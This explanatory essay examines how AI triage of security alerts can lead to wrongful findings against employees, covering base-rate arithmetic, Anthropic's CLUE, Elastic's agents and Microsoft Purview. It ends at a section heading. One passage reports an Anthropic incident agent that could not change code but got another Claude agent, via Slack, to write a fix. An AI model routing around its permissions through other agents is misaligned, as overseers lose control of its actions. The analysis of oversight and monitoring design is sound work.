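# Human review of AI security decisions that can cost people their jobs

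## How a security alert becomes a finding against an employee

Human review of AI security decisions means having a person check a security system's output or actions before anyone relies on them. It matters for employment because the software companies use to look for intruders also records what employees open, copy and send, and some of the resulting warnings are about employees. Language models now help sort those warnings. A sorting mistake can let a thief go unnoticed or start a process that ends with an innocent person losing their job.

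Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access causes harm, intentionally or by mistake. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the main public guidance on it in the United States, and revised its guide on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) gives examples that range from stealing information and sabotaging equipment to accidentally exposing sensitive data. The revision also adds material on staff who leave against their will, since security teams watch more closely around departures.

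### From a download to a dismissal

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a software company has resigned and has nine working days left. On a Tuesday evening, her account downloads 4,000 files from the company's code store, many times its usual daily volume. In *Anatomy of an Insider Threat Investigation*, a guest article for a security vendor, Loya (2026) names a large download by a departing employee as a typical starting point for an investigation.

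The download sets off an alert, a notice from a detection rule or model that some activity may be a security problem. The only human judgement involved was made some months earlier, when a member of the security team chose the download volume that would trigger the rule. Nobody has yet decided anything about the engineer, and the company can discard the alert without harming her.

The next step is triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate. An analyst in the security operations centre, the team that monitors a company's systems, usually does this, sometimes after software has done a first pass. The label given to an alert is called its disposition. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring Triage Process for AI Insider Risk Alerts* offers three: confirm the alert as a true positive and escalate it, dismiss it as benign, or flag it for further investigation. The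 term "true positive" can mislead at this stage, because the analyst can usually confirm only that the download took place and matched the rule. Yet the same guidance has the analyst notify human resources of "policy violations" once an alert is confirmed. A manager may then mistake a label meant for sorting alerts for a finding against the employee.

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring Triage Process for AI DLP Alerts* (DLP stands for data loss prevention) lists what the analyst should examine in an alert about data leaving the company: the user, the type of sensitive information, its location, what the software did in response, and whether the user overrode a warning. Microsoft cautions against closing alerts based on severity rating alone. The company can reopen a closed alert for as long as it keeps the logs, but the alert is no longer in the queue. Unless something else draws attention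 to it, the files may have left the company long before anyone looks again.

At any point after the alert, someone may order containment, a temporary step that stops possible harm without deciding who is to blame (here, suspending the engineer's account). Security staff normally have the authority to do this, and some products restrict access automatically. Staff can restore the account in minutes, but the engineer loses working time while it is suspended, and her colleagues may notice.

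Containment can come early, as it did for one Google engineer. According to the US Department of Justice, Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed an affidavit that she had not shared Google's confidential information with outsiders, which prosecutors allege was false. Google did not have to settle whether she had shared the information before revoking her access.

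Investigators try to establish what happened and who did it. They rely mainly on corroboration, which means checking a machine's output against the underlying data or other evidence before relying on it. They open some of the 4,000 files, check whether copies reached a private device, ask the manager what the engineer was working on, and hear the engineer's explanation. The work normally involves several departments. On January 28, 2026, CISA published a resource on assembling a multi-disciplinary team for it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Mimecast's training material on employee departures for *Incydr*, its commercial insider-risk product, makes security staff responsible for the privacy and security of individuals during an investigation, and lawyers responsible for the legal requirements of the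 separation. The company can drop an investigation, but that does not undo its effect on an employee who knows that colleagues suspected her of theft.

If the evidence holds up, the company makes a finding, which is a recorded conclusion that a named person broke a policy. Human resources or a senior manager usually decides this with legal advice. A sanction follows, such as a warning, dismissal or the loss of a security clearance. Although the engineer has resigned, her employer can still dismiss her before her notice runs out, refuse a reference, sue her or go to the police. It can also reverse the finding on appeal and reinstate her if it has dismissed her, but by then she may have spent months without pay and explained the dismissal to several prospective employers.

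### Three decisions that software can blur

Closing the alert, locking the account and marking the engineer as a violator are decisions about separate questions. They can look like milder and stronger versions of a single decision because a product may let an analyst do all three on one screen.

Whoever closes an alert decides that it needs no further attention. If that decision is wrong, the company misses an attack. A federal jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The security vendor Cyberhaven considers his case a failure of triage. It says Google detected risky uploads in December 2023 but discovered the wider pattern only 20 days later, after Ding had given notice, and that he kept full access in between.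 Cyberhaven concludes that a company of Google's size cannot rely on human analysts to catch such cases and needs AI triage. Although Cyberhaven sells such tools and the pattern was easier to see in hindsight, the delay was still harmful.

The decision to lock the account depends on whether waiting for more evidence could allow serious harm. A lock needs far less proof than an accusation, because an unnecessary lock interrupts the employee's work, while a mistaken finding can take away her livelihood. A finding requires establishing that she took the action, did so without permission, and knew what she was doing.

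Official guidance on insider threats focuses on preventing harm, which is another reason not to treat its assessments as findings. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* sets out four steps: define, detect and identify, assess, and manage. The assessment is meant to prevent an incident, whether intentional or not. When a person appears to have the interest, motive and ability to do damage, a threat management team recommends ways to monitor and reduce the risk. Someone who has broken no rule could fit that description. The assessment may justify monitoring the engineer more closely, but it does not establish that she stole anything.

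### What logs leave out

A log entry records which files an account copied, when, and from which device and network address. Whether the copying broke a rule often depends on facts outside the log. The entries could be the same whether an engineer's manager verbally asked her to copy the project for her successor, she believed that some of the files were her own, or she was taking the code to a competitor.

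Context helps reviewers interpret an alert, but it isn't conclusive. Microsoft gives the example of a sudden rise in queries to its AI assistant, Copilot, which carries a different risk if the employee is leaving than if they are joining a new project. But departing employees also have honest reasons to move files in bulk, such as handing over projects and clearing out personal documents. Overriding a warning is better evidence of intent than a high volume of activity, though someone with permission would override it too.

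Mistakes are also more common than thefts. In their literature review, *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe unintentional insiders as the largest group and attribute 80% of their actions to human error. Intentional insiders are far fewer but can do more damage. A company will normally want to treat a careless employee differently from a thief, so an investigator has to establish intent with evidence other than a file count.

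Logs can mislead even about who acted. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated 51 days at a company with three problem employees and gave the records to ten language models. The models first triaged staff, then issued verdicts on those they had escalated. In one episode, an attacker named Jax phones a colleague, Chris, as part of a scheme to steal his login. Seventeen minutes later, a session opens on Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac at a residential address. Chris's normal sessions continue the same day from his usual device on the company network.

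All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still classed Chris, the victim, as suspicious or as a likely threat. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, on the grounds that an unknown device and a different login method, alongside his ordinary activity, suggested that someone else was using the account. This is one victim in one invented company, so eight in ten is not a general rate of false accusation. The number is less worrying than the fact that models from several developers misinterpreted the evidence in the same way. A company that asked one of them to check another would have received a confident second opinion against Chris. Flynt could score the verdicts because the simulation came with an answer key, which a real investigator does not have.

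### Degrees of automation

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment at a distance, and adopts a five-level scale for AI agents. Three degrees are enough for the decisions in the engineer's case:

- **The system advises.** It may propose closing the alert or suspending the account, but nothing takes effect until a person decides. This is a human in the loop.
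- **The system acts unless stopped.** It suspends the account, and a person who is watching can step in. This is a human on the loop.
- **The system acts alone.** It closes the alert or suspends the account with nobody watching, and people find out afterwards if they find out at all. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for its highest level of autonomy.

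Labels for human oversight are not standard. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) applies "human-in-the-loop" to agents that carry out defined security tasks themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional situations, which is much closer to acting alone. A more reliable test is what happens if no analyst responds. An advisory system leaves the engineer's access in place, while a system that acts unless stopped removes it.

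A single product can automate different decisions to different degrees. It might close routine alerts alone, suspend accounts unless an analyst objects, and only advise on whether anyone broke a policy. In practice, an advisory system works much like one that acts alone if the reviewer accepts every recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that ask a user to approve consequential actions.

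### Why a good detector still flags innocent people

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 20 break a data rule in a given month. Its detector catches 90% of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 rule-breakers and about 100 of the 9,980 people who did nothing wrong.

A false positive is an alert or finding that points to wrongdoing where there was none. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 18 out of 118, or about 15%. If *b* is the proportion of employees who break the rule, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate at which the detector flags innocent people, then:

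precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998) ≈ 0.15

Now add an AI triage system that removes 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones.

| Stage | Rule-breakers | Innocent employees | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | 20 | 9,980 | 99.8% |
| Flagged by the detector | 18 | about 100 | 85% |
| Left after AI triage | about 17 | about 10 | 37% |

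The triage spared about 90 people an investigation but missed one more rule-breaker. However, more than a third of the remaining people are innocent, and at that rate the company would wrongly pass on about 120 cases a year.

The result depends heavily on how common the offence is. If only two employees broke the rule, about 85% of those left after triage would be innocent. The offence may be much more common among leavers. Gelman and colleagues cite a figure from DTEX, an insider-risk vendor, that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. At that rate, about 94% of the leavers flagged by the same detector would be guilty, even before triage. Relying on that 94% in the engineer's case would be unwise, because the 15% figure comes from a company that sells monitoring, and a false-flag rate of 1% is hard to believe for people who are handing over their work.

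The example also assumes that triage removes nine in ten false flags, whatever caused them. But the detector and the triage model often use the same logs, so when one misclassifies an innocent download as theft, the other may too, as happened to Chris.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999) calculated that intrusion detectors would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for an alarm to be good evidence of an intrusion, and doubted that anyone could achieve it. The required rate varies with the setting, but the worked example gives a similar order of magnitude. For 99% of the people left after triage to be rule-breakers, the combined system could wrongly flag only about one in 58,000 innocent employees.

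Published tests of insider detection mostly fall well short of that. On CERT, a standard research dataset, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that its best system found 81% of the insiders with 58% precision, so about two in five of the accounts it flagged belonged to innocent people. The paper describes CERT as real company data, while Flynt describes it as synthetic, so the figure may not carry over to a working company. Older language models did much worse in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), where Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 9% precision and a 10% false-alarm rate. The test set had 381 ordinary logs and four insider ones, so a model that flagged nothing would have been 99% accurate. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore very weak evidence that the people its product flags did anything wrong.

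Models also differ widely in how many innocent people they flag. Flynt's simulation tested models on records from before anyone had misbehaved. Most models escalated one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B escalated 39.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false accusations but lets more guilty employees go undetected. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumes a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supported. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter setting would fail only 39 loyal employees but let eight spies pass.

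No single threshold suits every decision, because some errors do more harm than others. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoy systems that attract malicious insiders, finds that the evidence threshold that minimizes losses depends on the harm of malicious exposure relative to that of falsely accusing someone innocent. In the simplest version of this reasoning, acting is worthwhile when the probability of wrongdoing exceeds *H* / (*H* + *L*), where *H* is the harm of acting against an innocent person and *L* is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. If missing a theft is 50 times as bad as needlessly locking an account, a 2% probability justifies the lock. If a wrongful dismissal is 20 times as bad as keeping a guilty employee, dismissal needs a probability above 95%. These ratios are invented, and reasonable people would choose others. Under these assumptions,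 the 63% precision left after AI triage is more than enough to lock an account but far too low to dismiss someone.

The National Research Council gave similar advice about the polygraph. Doctors can screen with an imperfect test because they often have a more accurate one to follow it. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the Council advised that agencies, if they used it for screening at all, should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation and never as a basis for personnel action. An employer investigating a download is in a better position because it can examine the laptop, read the files and ask the manager.

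## AI alert triage at Anthropic and Elastic

The worked example used a hypothetical triage system, but Anthropic and Elastic have described real ones that they run on their own alerts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, built its system in-house. Elastic sells search and security software and uses its own products internally. Neither company presents its system as a way to judge employees, although both systems examine what named employees did. Both companies' accounts also promote their products and cite no outside check of their figures.

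### How CLUE handles an alert

In a post of May 12, 2026, Anthropic described CLUE, short for "Claude Looks Up Evidence". Its security analysts used to investigate an alert by switching between five or six tools, each with its own query language. CLUE does most of that searching before an analyst sees the alert:

1. A detection rule produces an alert and CLUE receives it.
2. Claude looks for context in Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses (large stores of company records). It tries to establish who the user is, what they were working on and whether the activity is normal for their team.
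3. Claude assigns one of four dispositions: false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour.
4. Claude adds a confidence score, which analysts use to decide where to look first.

Analysts can then ask follow-up questions in ordinary English. One instance of Claude directs several others, which search the logs in parallel, and the system combines their results into a summary within three or four minutes. An average investigation involves 25 tool calls (requests to other systems) and nearly 11 database queries. Anthropic keeps the transcripts, so a reviewer can see what Claude examined and how it reached its conclusion.

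Searching Slack can supply some facts that logs leave out. If the departing engineer's manager had asked her in writing to copy the project, CLUE could find the message, which would be good evidence in her favour, and treat the download as expected behaviour. CLUE could not find a spoken request, so a search that finds no permission is weak evidence against her.

Separate labels for "true positive" and "malicious" improve on a single label, but Anthropic does not define any of its four labels. "Malicious" reasonably describes malware from an outside attacker, but when applied to an employee it is a claim about intent. Anthropic also does not report whether the confidence scores are reliable, for example whether Claude is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

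CLUE may investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic considers this an advantage, because a second approach sometimes finds evidence that the first missed. That is a good argument when the target is an intruder, but the variation would be harder to defend if two employees did the same thing and only one was labelled malicious.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reports that false positives fell from about one in three alerts to 7%. This appears to refer to the alerts that analysts spend time on, since Anthropic adds that analysts can now concentrate on signals that matter. If so, about 33 of every 100 alerts used to be false. To reach 7%, CLUE would have to set aside about 28 of those, leaving analysts with 72 alerts, of which 67 are genuine and five are false.

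Suppose CLUE also set aside ten genuine alerts by mistake, leaving 57 genuine alerts and four false ones. The false-positive rate would still be 7%. The rate therefore doesn't measure how many attacks CLUE misses. It also doesn't mean that 93% of the people named in the remaining alerts did something wrong, because the engineer's download could count as a true positive even if she had permission.

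Over 30 days, CLUE ran roughly 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls, which Anthropic estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. At 25 tool calls per investigation, that is about 1,100 investigations at 1.7 hours each. But Anthropic also says that analysts could not reasonably have run so many queries by hand, which means that much of the 1,870 hours is work nobody would have done rather than time that staff saved.

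The extra work still has value because CLUE examines every incoming alert, including weak signals that analysts previously had no time for. This also means that the security team investigates employee activity that would once have gone unnoticed, most of it presumably innocent.

Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's dispositions and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed, and how often analysts catch something Claude would have missed. The company has not published an error rate for either.

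### Checking on three contractors

Anthropic also demonstrated CLUE by asking it whether three contractors had opened any documents in the past two months that they shouldn't have. Jackie Bow, the technical lead of the team that built CLUE, says this would normally take at least half a day. An analyst would have to search the access logs, compare them with each contractor's permissions and check how the company had classified the documents. CLUE planned the search, ran the queries and produced a summary with recommendations in minutes.

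In the demonstration, someone named three people and asked the system to look for improper access, rather than starting from an alert. Companies have good reasons to run such checks, and Anthropic calls this one a common data-governance scenario, but the output is about possible wrongdoing by named people.

The logs might show that a contractor opened a restricted document. If the contractor's permissions allowed it, whoever set them may have made the mistake. A colleague may have sent the contractor a link, or the company may have restricted the document only after the contractor read it. CLUE shows every query it ran, so an investigator can confirm that the search was sound, but that would not establish whether any of these things happened. The contractor might know, but Anthropic describes no step at which anyone asks. It also does not say whether the contractors were real, what CLUE recommended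 or what anyone did in response.

When a check took half a day, an analyst needed a fairly good reason to start one. If it takes minutes, a company can check many more people on much weaker grounds, and a larger share of those it flags will be innocent. Anthropic is considering going further by having Claude search continuously for behaviour that looks normal individually but unusual in aggregate.

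### What Anthropic leaves to people

Anthropic's post on CLUE does not specify which dispositions close an alert without human review, or how the company decides cases about its own staff. For other companies, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends a triage agent with read-only access, whose dispositions a human can accept, reject or escalate, and leaves containment decisions to people. It suggests starting with one noisy detection rule, comparing the agent with a human reviewer for two weeks, and expanding if the agreement rate is "tolerable", but does not give a number.

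Dropzone AI's *Anthropic's Claude-Powered SOC* reports that Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic, told a conference in 2025 that the company had no first-line or second-line team triaging alerts. According to this account, Claude investigates the alerts and passes edge cases to people. If so, some routine alerts probably close without human review. But the account is second-hand, and Dropzone AI sells a competing product.

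People carry out at least some investigations of staff. Anthropic has advertised for an insider-risk investigator to run cases from start to finish, work with legal and human resources, and interview employees. A copy of the advert on another jobs site adds that the investigator would triage alerts and use Claude. Neither version states whether a disposition from CLUE is enough to open a case, or who makes a finding at the end.

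The team does not appear to have filled these gaps in any later public statement. The summary of Bow's conference talk, Databricks' *Security at Anthropic*, mentions design decisions and trade-offs but not automatic closing or personnel cases. Anthropic may well have clear internal rules on both, but outsiders, including job applicants, cannot tell what they are.

### Elastic's three agents

Elastic has published much more detail than Anthropic, including parts of its prompts. In its first attempt, the agents saw little beyond the alert itself, their verdicts were correct about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) explains how the company raised accuracy to 92% by giving the agents more context, without changing the underlying model.

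Before any agent starts, conventional software retrieves the investigation guide written by the engineers who created the detection rule. It then finds cases from the previous 30 days that involved the same rule, along with the analysts' reasons for closing them. It also looks up the user in Workday, a human resources system, to see whether they joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or work in a higher-risk area such as the help desk.

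The three agents then run in sequence. The Pattern Finder compares the alert with past cases and recommends a severity. The L1 Investigation Agent follows the investigation guide, runs further queries and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The Summarizer turns the results into a short comment for the analyst.

Elastic's form for the Pattern Finder's output includes a field called "high_risk_employee", with the options "new hire", "leaving soon" and "no". In the earlier example, the Pattern Finder would mark the engineer "leaving soon" before anyone had considered what she copied. Her departure is relevant, but the field's name labels her a high-risk employee on the basis of a statistical risk factor. If the detection rule already singles out departing employees, the system may count her resignation twice.

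Past alerts can have a similar effect. The Pattern Finder's prompt includes an instruction to compare usernames across earlier cases, with the note "repeat offenders?". Someone whose ordinary work keeps triggering a badly designed rule could look more suspicious each time, because alerts stay in an employee's history even after analysts dismiss them. The agent does see the dismissals and the employee's job title, which should help it recognize the pattern as harmless.

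### What 92% correctness means

Elastic measures correctness by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst chose for closing the case. This measures agreement, which matches accuracy only if the analysts are right. Analysts who have just read the AI's verdict are not an independent check on it.

Let *a* be the share of verdicts that the AI gets right and *c* the share of its errors that analysts catch. If analysts never overrule a correct verdict, then:

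agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

If analysts catch every error, 92% agreement means the system is 92% accurate. But a system that is only 80% accurate would also get 92% agreement if analysts caught 40% of its errors and accepted the other 60% (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92). Elastic does not report how many errors its analysts miss.

The improvement from 60% may be overstated for the same reason. At 60%, analysts ignored the summaries and judged cases more or less independently. As the verdicts improved, analysts began to check the summary and close the case straight away. The extra context probably improved the verdicts, but some of the increase could have come from analysts deferring to them.

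Accuracy also depends on the mix of alerts. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times and produced 48 false positives. A system that always answered "false positive" would be 96% correct on that rule but miss both real problems. Elastic does not break down its 92% by type of verdict, so readers cannot tell how well the agents handle the rare alerts that are real problems.

Errors can also reinforce themselves. Elastic's prompt instructs the Pattern Finder to treat the analyst's closure reason as the truth, so if an analyst accepts a mistaken verdict, the agents will treat it as a reliable precedent for the next 30 days. Correcting the mistake should instead improve later verdicts.

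### Approving a verdict with one click

Elastic sends the AI's summary to a Slack channel, where analysts now clear most alerts with one click. A button marked "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to the analyst, fills out the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. Elastic prompts the Summarizer to open with one or two sentences "Written for an analyst who has 5 seconds. No jargon, no hedging."

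This design is sensible for a familiar technical alert. A failed login from a misconfigured server does not need a long explanation, and Elastic's analysts had already shown that they would not read one. An analyst who disagrees with the AI can choose another closure reason and explain what it got wrong.

Elastic does not say that it uses the same button in personnel cases, but doing so would be much more serious. Suppose the agents concluded that the engineer's download was suspicious. With one click, an analyst would sign notes that software had filled out. Human resources would then receive what looked like a reviewed case, with no way to tell whether the analyst had spent an hour on it or five seconds.

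The ban on hedging would make this worse, because the analyst most needs to know what remains uncertain, such as whether the engineer had permission and whether the files left the company. Elastic's longer investigation report has a field for whom to ask, but the button lets the analyst close the case without asking anyone.

### The case for closing technical alerts automatically

Elastic also closes some alerts without an analyst. According to a companion post, predefined database queries remove the obvious false positives before any language model runs. One query checks whether the network address in the alert had a low-risk login in the past 24 hours, which Elastic takes as a sign that someone there used a phishing-resistant sign-in method. If it did, the software closes the alert and records the reason.

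An Initial Triage agent reviews the remaining alerts using information from more than 20 data sources, and closes those it labels false positives with high confidence. The rest go to specialized agents, which gather evidence about particular systems such as Macs or cloud accounts. A Final Review agent then considers each case and can also close it as a high-confidence false positive. If this agent is highly confident that the alert is real, the software can raise the case's severity and message an analyst. The software can therefore clear someone without human review, but a person decides what to do about a suspicion.

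The main argument for closing alerts automatically is that there are too many for people to review, so many would otherwise get no decision. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of security operations teams cannot keep pace, and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing 3,000 alerts a day would take 750 hours, or about 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

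Bow says that analysts examine alerts in less detail once they have seen too many in a day. If software handles the repetitive ones, analysts have more time for those that need judgement. Closing an alert also doesn't involve accusing anyone.

The main argument against automatic closing is that nobody complains when software closes an alert about a real attack, whereas an employee who is wrongly locked out will call the help desk. Elastic accepts that its system can miss unusual cases that a human would catch, and that a wrongly tagged detection rule can cause some checks to be skipped. It records a reason for every automatic closure so that analysts can review them later, but this helps only if someone does so, for instance by checking a random sample. The 92% figure doesn't cover these alerts, because no analyst chose a closure reason to compare with the verdict.

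There is a stronger argument for closing many technical alerts without human review. A company that insists on human review of every alert will probably review some in a hurry and others not at all. But the check used to close an alert has to test for the suspected problem that triggered it. A strong login from a familiar address is good evidence that an outsider has not stolen someone's password, but it is no evidence that an employee is behaving honestly, since a dishonest employee would log in normally. Elastic's published query does not require the login to belong to the user in the alert, so a colleague's login from the same office address could satisfy it.

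Elastic's engineers can avoid this problem by choosing which checks apply to each detection rule. They need to take the same care with staff data. Elastic lists "new employee" among its reasons for closing an alert automatically, while the three-agent system treats recent hires as high-risk. Both could be right, because people in their first week normally use an unfamiliar laptop but don't normally download files in bulk.

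### An agent that asked another agent for help

Closing alerts automatically is safer if the software can do nothing else, but that can be difficult to guarantee. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that handles the paperwork and early diagnosis when a production system fails. Anthropic allowed it only to read production logs, use Slack to run the response, and draft a document for the review afterwards. It could not change code. The worst outcome the security team could think of was some mildly sensitive log entries appearing in a restricted Slack channel.

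In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the failure before the responsible engineer arrived. It then used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the code before it went into production.

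Nothing went wrong, and Anthropic has since made this kind of cooperation a regular part of its incident response. But the security team had not anticipated it. The agent had permission to post in Slack, and another agent could act on what it read there, so the first agent could cause changes it had no permission to make itself. Clinton also discusses the episode in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* and concludes that an agent's limits have to account for its access to other agents.

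Clinton describes the episode as having a human on the loop because it took place in a Slack channel where people could see it. This overstates the human oversight, since the engineer had not arrived and the team worked out the agent's reasoning from logs afterwards. A visible channel is a weak safeguard if nobody is reading it. The effective safeguard was the code review, because the fix could not take effect until a person approved it.

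Clinton's lesson is to limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on beliefs about what today's model can do. The old model had never contacted another agent in this way, but the upgraded one did. Instructions are also a weaker limit than permissions. Elastic tells its specialized agents not to give verdicts, but they could still give one. Its Pattern Finder has no tools, so it cannot lock an account whatever its instructions are. Malicious text could still distort what the agent writes and mislead the next agent, so Elastic goes too far in claiming that the lack of tools also prevents such text from overriding the agent's behaviour.

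The same reasoning applies to alerts about employees. If a company wants a person to decide whether to suspend the engineer's account, the system that suspends accounts should refuse any request without a named person's approval, whichever agent sends it. Denying the triage agent the power to suspend accounts is not enough, because it might be able to message another agent that manages them.

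## Software that looks for insiders at Microsoft and OpenAI

Anthropic's CLUE and Elastic's agents mostly look for intruders, though employees' names turn up in the process. Microsoft sells a product called Purview Insider Risk Management that searches the activity logs of Microsoft 365, the company's office software, for signs that employees are leaking data, stealing it or breaking security rules. OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT more narrowly, to find out who has been talking to the press.

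### How Purview scores an employee

An administrator first sets up a policy, usually from a template. Microsoft provides templates for data theft by departing users, leaks by "risky users" and misuse of patient records, among others. The policy determines which employees the software scores, what event starts the scoring and which activities count.

Several templates need data from human resources. According to Microsoft's *Get started with insider risk management*, customers can import termination dates, last working days, performance reviews, performance improvement plans and changes in job level. If the engineer's employer used the template for departing users, her resignation could start the scoring, and the 4,000 files would add to her score.

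A resignation is a reasonable trigger, but the case for the "risky users" templates is weaker. Microsoft treats a poor review, a demotion or placement on an improvement plan as an "employment stressor" event, though it accepts that most people do not respond maliciously. A manager can therefore bring an employee under closer surveillance by giving her a bad review, even if there is no sign that she has mishandled data.

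According to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities and alerts*, the software scores an alert based on the type of activity, how often it happened, the user's history of risky activity, and anything that makes the activity more serious. It converts the score into a severity level, which customers cannot customize. The level can rise if more activity accumulates before anyone triages the alert. If the engineer spends her last week copying projects for her successor, her alert could become more severe even though nobody has learned more about her reasons.

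Purview also gives the person in each case a risk score, which it recalculates every 24 hours from all their active alerts. Companies can boost the scores of people in a priority group or those who could have an unusually high impact. This helps reviewers decide whose alerts to read first, because a leak by a senior administrator could do more damage. But a boosted score partly measures how much harm someone could do, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the probability that they have done harm.

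### How the triage agent ranks alerts

Customers can also switch on a triage agent that runs on Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff. It sorts alerts into "Needs attention", "Less urgent" and "Not categorized". Microsoft says the ranking depends on activity risk (chiefly the danger that data will leave the company) and user risk, which includes whether the person belongs to a priority group and how many active cases there are against them. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* also lists recent HR signals and role changes as factors. In March, Microsoft (2026) announced a version that also shows the analyst the person's role, last working date and earlier alerts.

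The engineer's resignation could count more than once, as with Elastic's agents. It could put her under a policy, move her alert up the queue and appear again in the summary the analyst reads.

"Not categorized" includes alerts that the agent could not process because of an error or an unsupported activity, so it does not mean low risk. The preview version read only files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and skipped alerts that contained only email or device activity. It could easily have skipped an alert about an employee copying files to a USB stick. Microsoft advises analysts to examine uncategorized alerts themselves.

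Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of what administrators can instruct the agent to do. Its training material gives a plain-English example that asks the agent to focus on users who shared confidential designs externally after a resignation notice. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* suggests prioritizing people in sensitive departments. But Microsoft's overview of its Purview agents says that only a separate agent for data loss prevention accepts custom instructions, and that these can refer only to the content of documents, not to behaviour. A notice that Microsoft (2025) updated in November may partly explain the conflict. It said the company would temporarily disable new instructions for the insider-risk agent, ignore existing ones, and bring the feature back in 2026.

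The accounts also differ on how the agent uses feedback. According to the November notice, it does not retain analysts' corrections, but according to the deployment guide, it applies them to future alerts about the same user and policy. If the guide is right, an analyst's mistake could carry over to later alerts, as at Elastic. A customer would have to test the agent to find out which account is correct.

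Even a working instruction may not do what its author intended. In Microsoft's example for the data-loss agent, an administrator asks for content that is related to tax or finance and contains more than five credit card or social security numbers. The agent translates this into a logical expression without enough brackets. If "and" takes precedence over "or", as in most programming languages, any document about tax qualifies, even if it contains no such numbers. The agent also changes "more than five" to "five or more". Here the only harm is that some alerts get too high a priority, but an administrator writing an instruction about people who have resigned should read the translation before using it.

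### Who can see the names

By default, Purview hides names from the analysts and investigators who review alerts. In Microsoft's example, John Smith appears as "ANON2340". Hiding names protects privacy and makes it harder for an analyst to go easy on a friend or pursue someone they dislike.

A company can turn off the pseudonyms that hide users' names. According to Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management*, one setting covers every policy, and turning the pseudonyms off reveals the names of everyone with a current or past match. People in the role group for administrators can change settings but cannot open alerts or cases. Analysts and investigators can open both, but they would need someone else to change the setting to find out who ANON2340 is.

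However, Microsoft also offers one role group that combines all the permissions. Its members can write policies, investigate the people those policies flag, request and approve recordings of an employee's screen, and read the audit log of their own actions. A small security team might choose this group for convenience, but it would lose most of the protection that separate roles provide.

Names also reappear when someone exports alerts through Microsoft's programming interface or to eDiscovery, its tool for legal investigations. This is hard to avoid in a legal case, which must concern an actual person. Other features give companies a reason to reveal names earlier. According to a mirrored copy of Microsoft's documentation, a graph that connects a user's activity to company data will not load while names are hidden. Securitysentinel's blog post *NOW IN PREVIEW* listed the lack of support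 for pseudonyms as a limitation of the early version of the triage agent, though this may have changed.

In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts would be able to read employees' AI prompts and the responses when Purview links them to a risk indicator, even with names hidden. An "authorized analyst" can take a permitted step to reveal the names, but Microsoft does not specify who counts as authorized. heise online's *Microsoft Purview* compared removable privacy protection to a square circle. That is somewhat harsh, since an investigator must eventually learn whom a case concerns. The access to prompts may matter more, because people often identify themselves in what they write, as an employee would by asking Copilot to improve her resignation letter.

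Hiding names protects people least in small teams. If the agent shows that ANON2340 is an engineer whose last day is a week from Friday, her colleagues in security may recognize her.

### When human resources and lawyers enter

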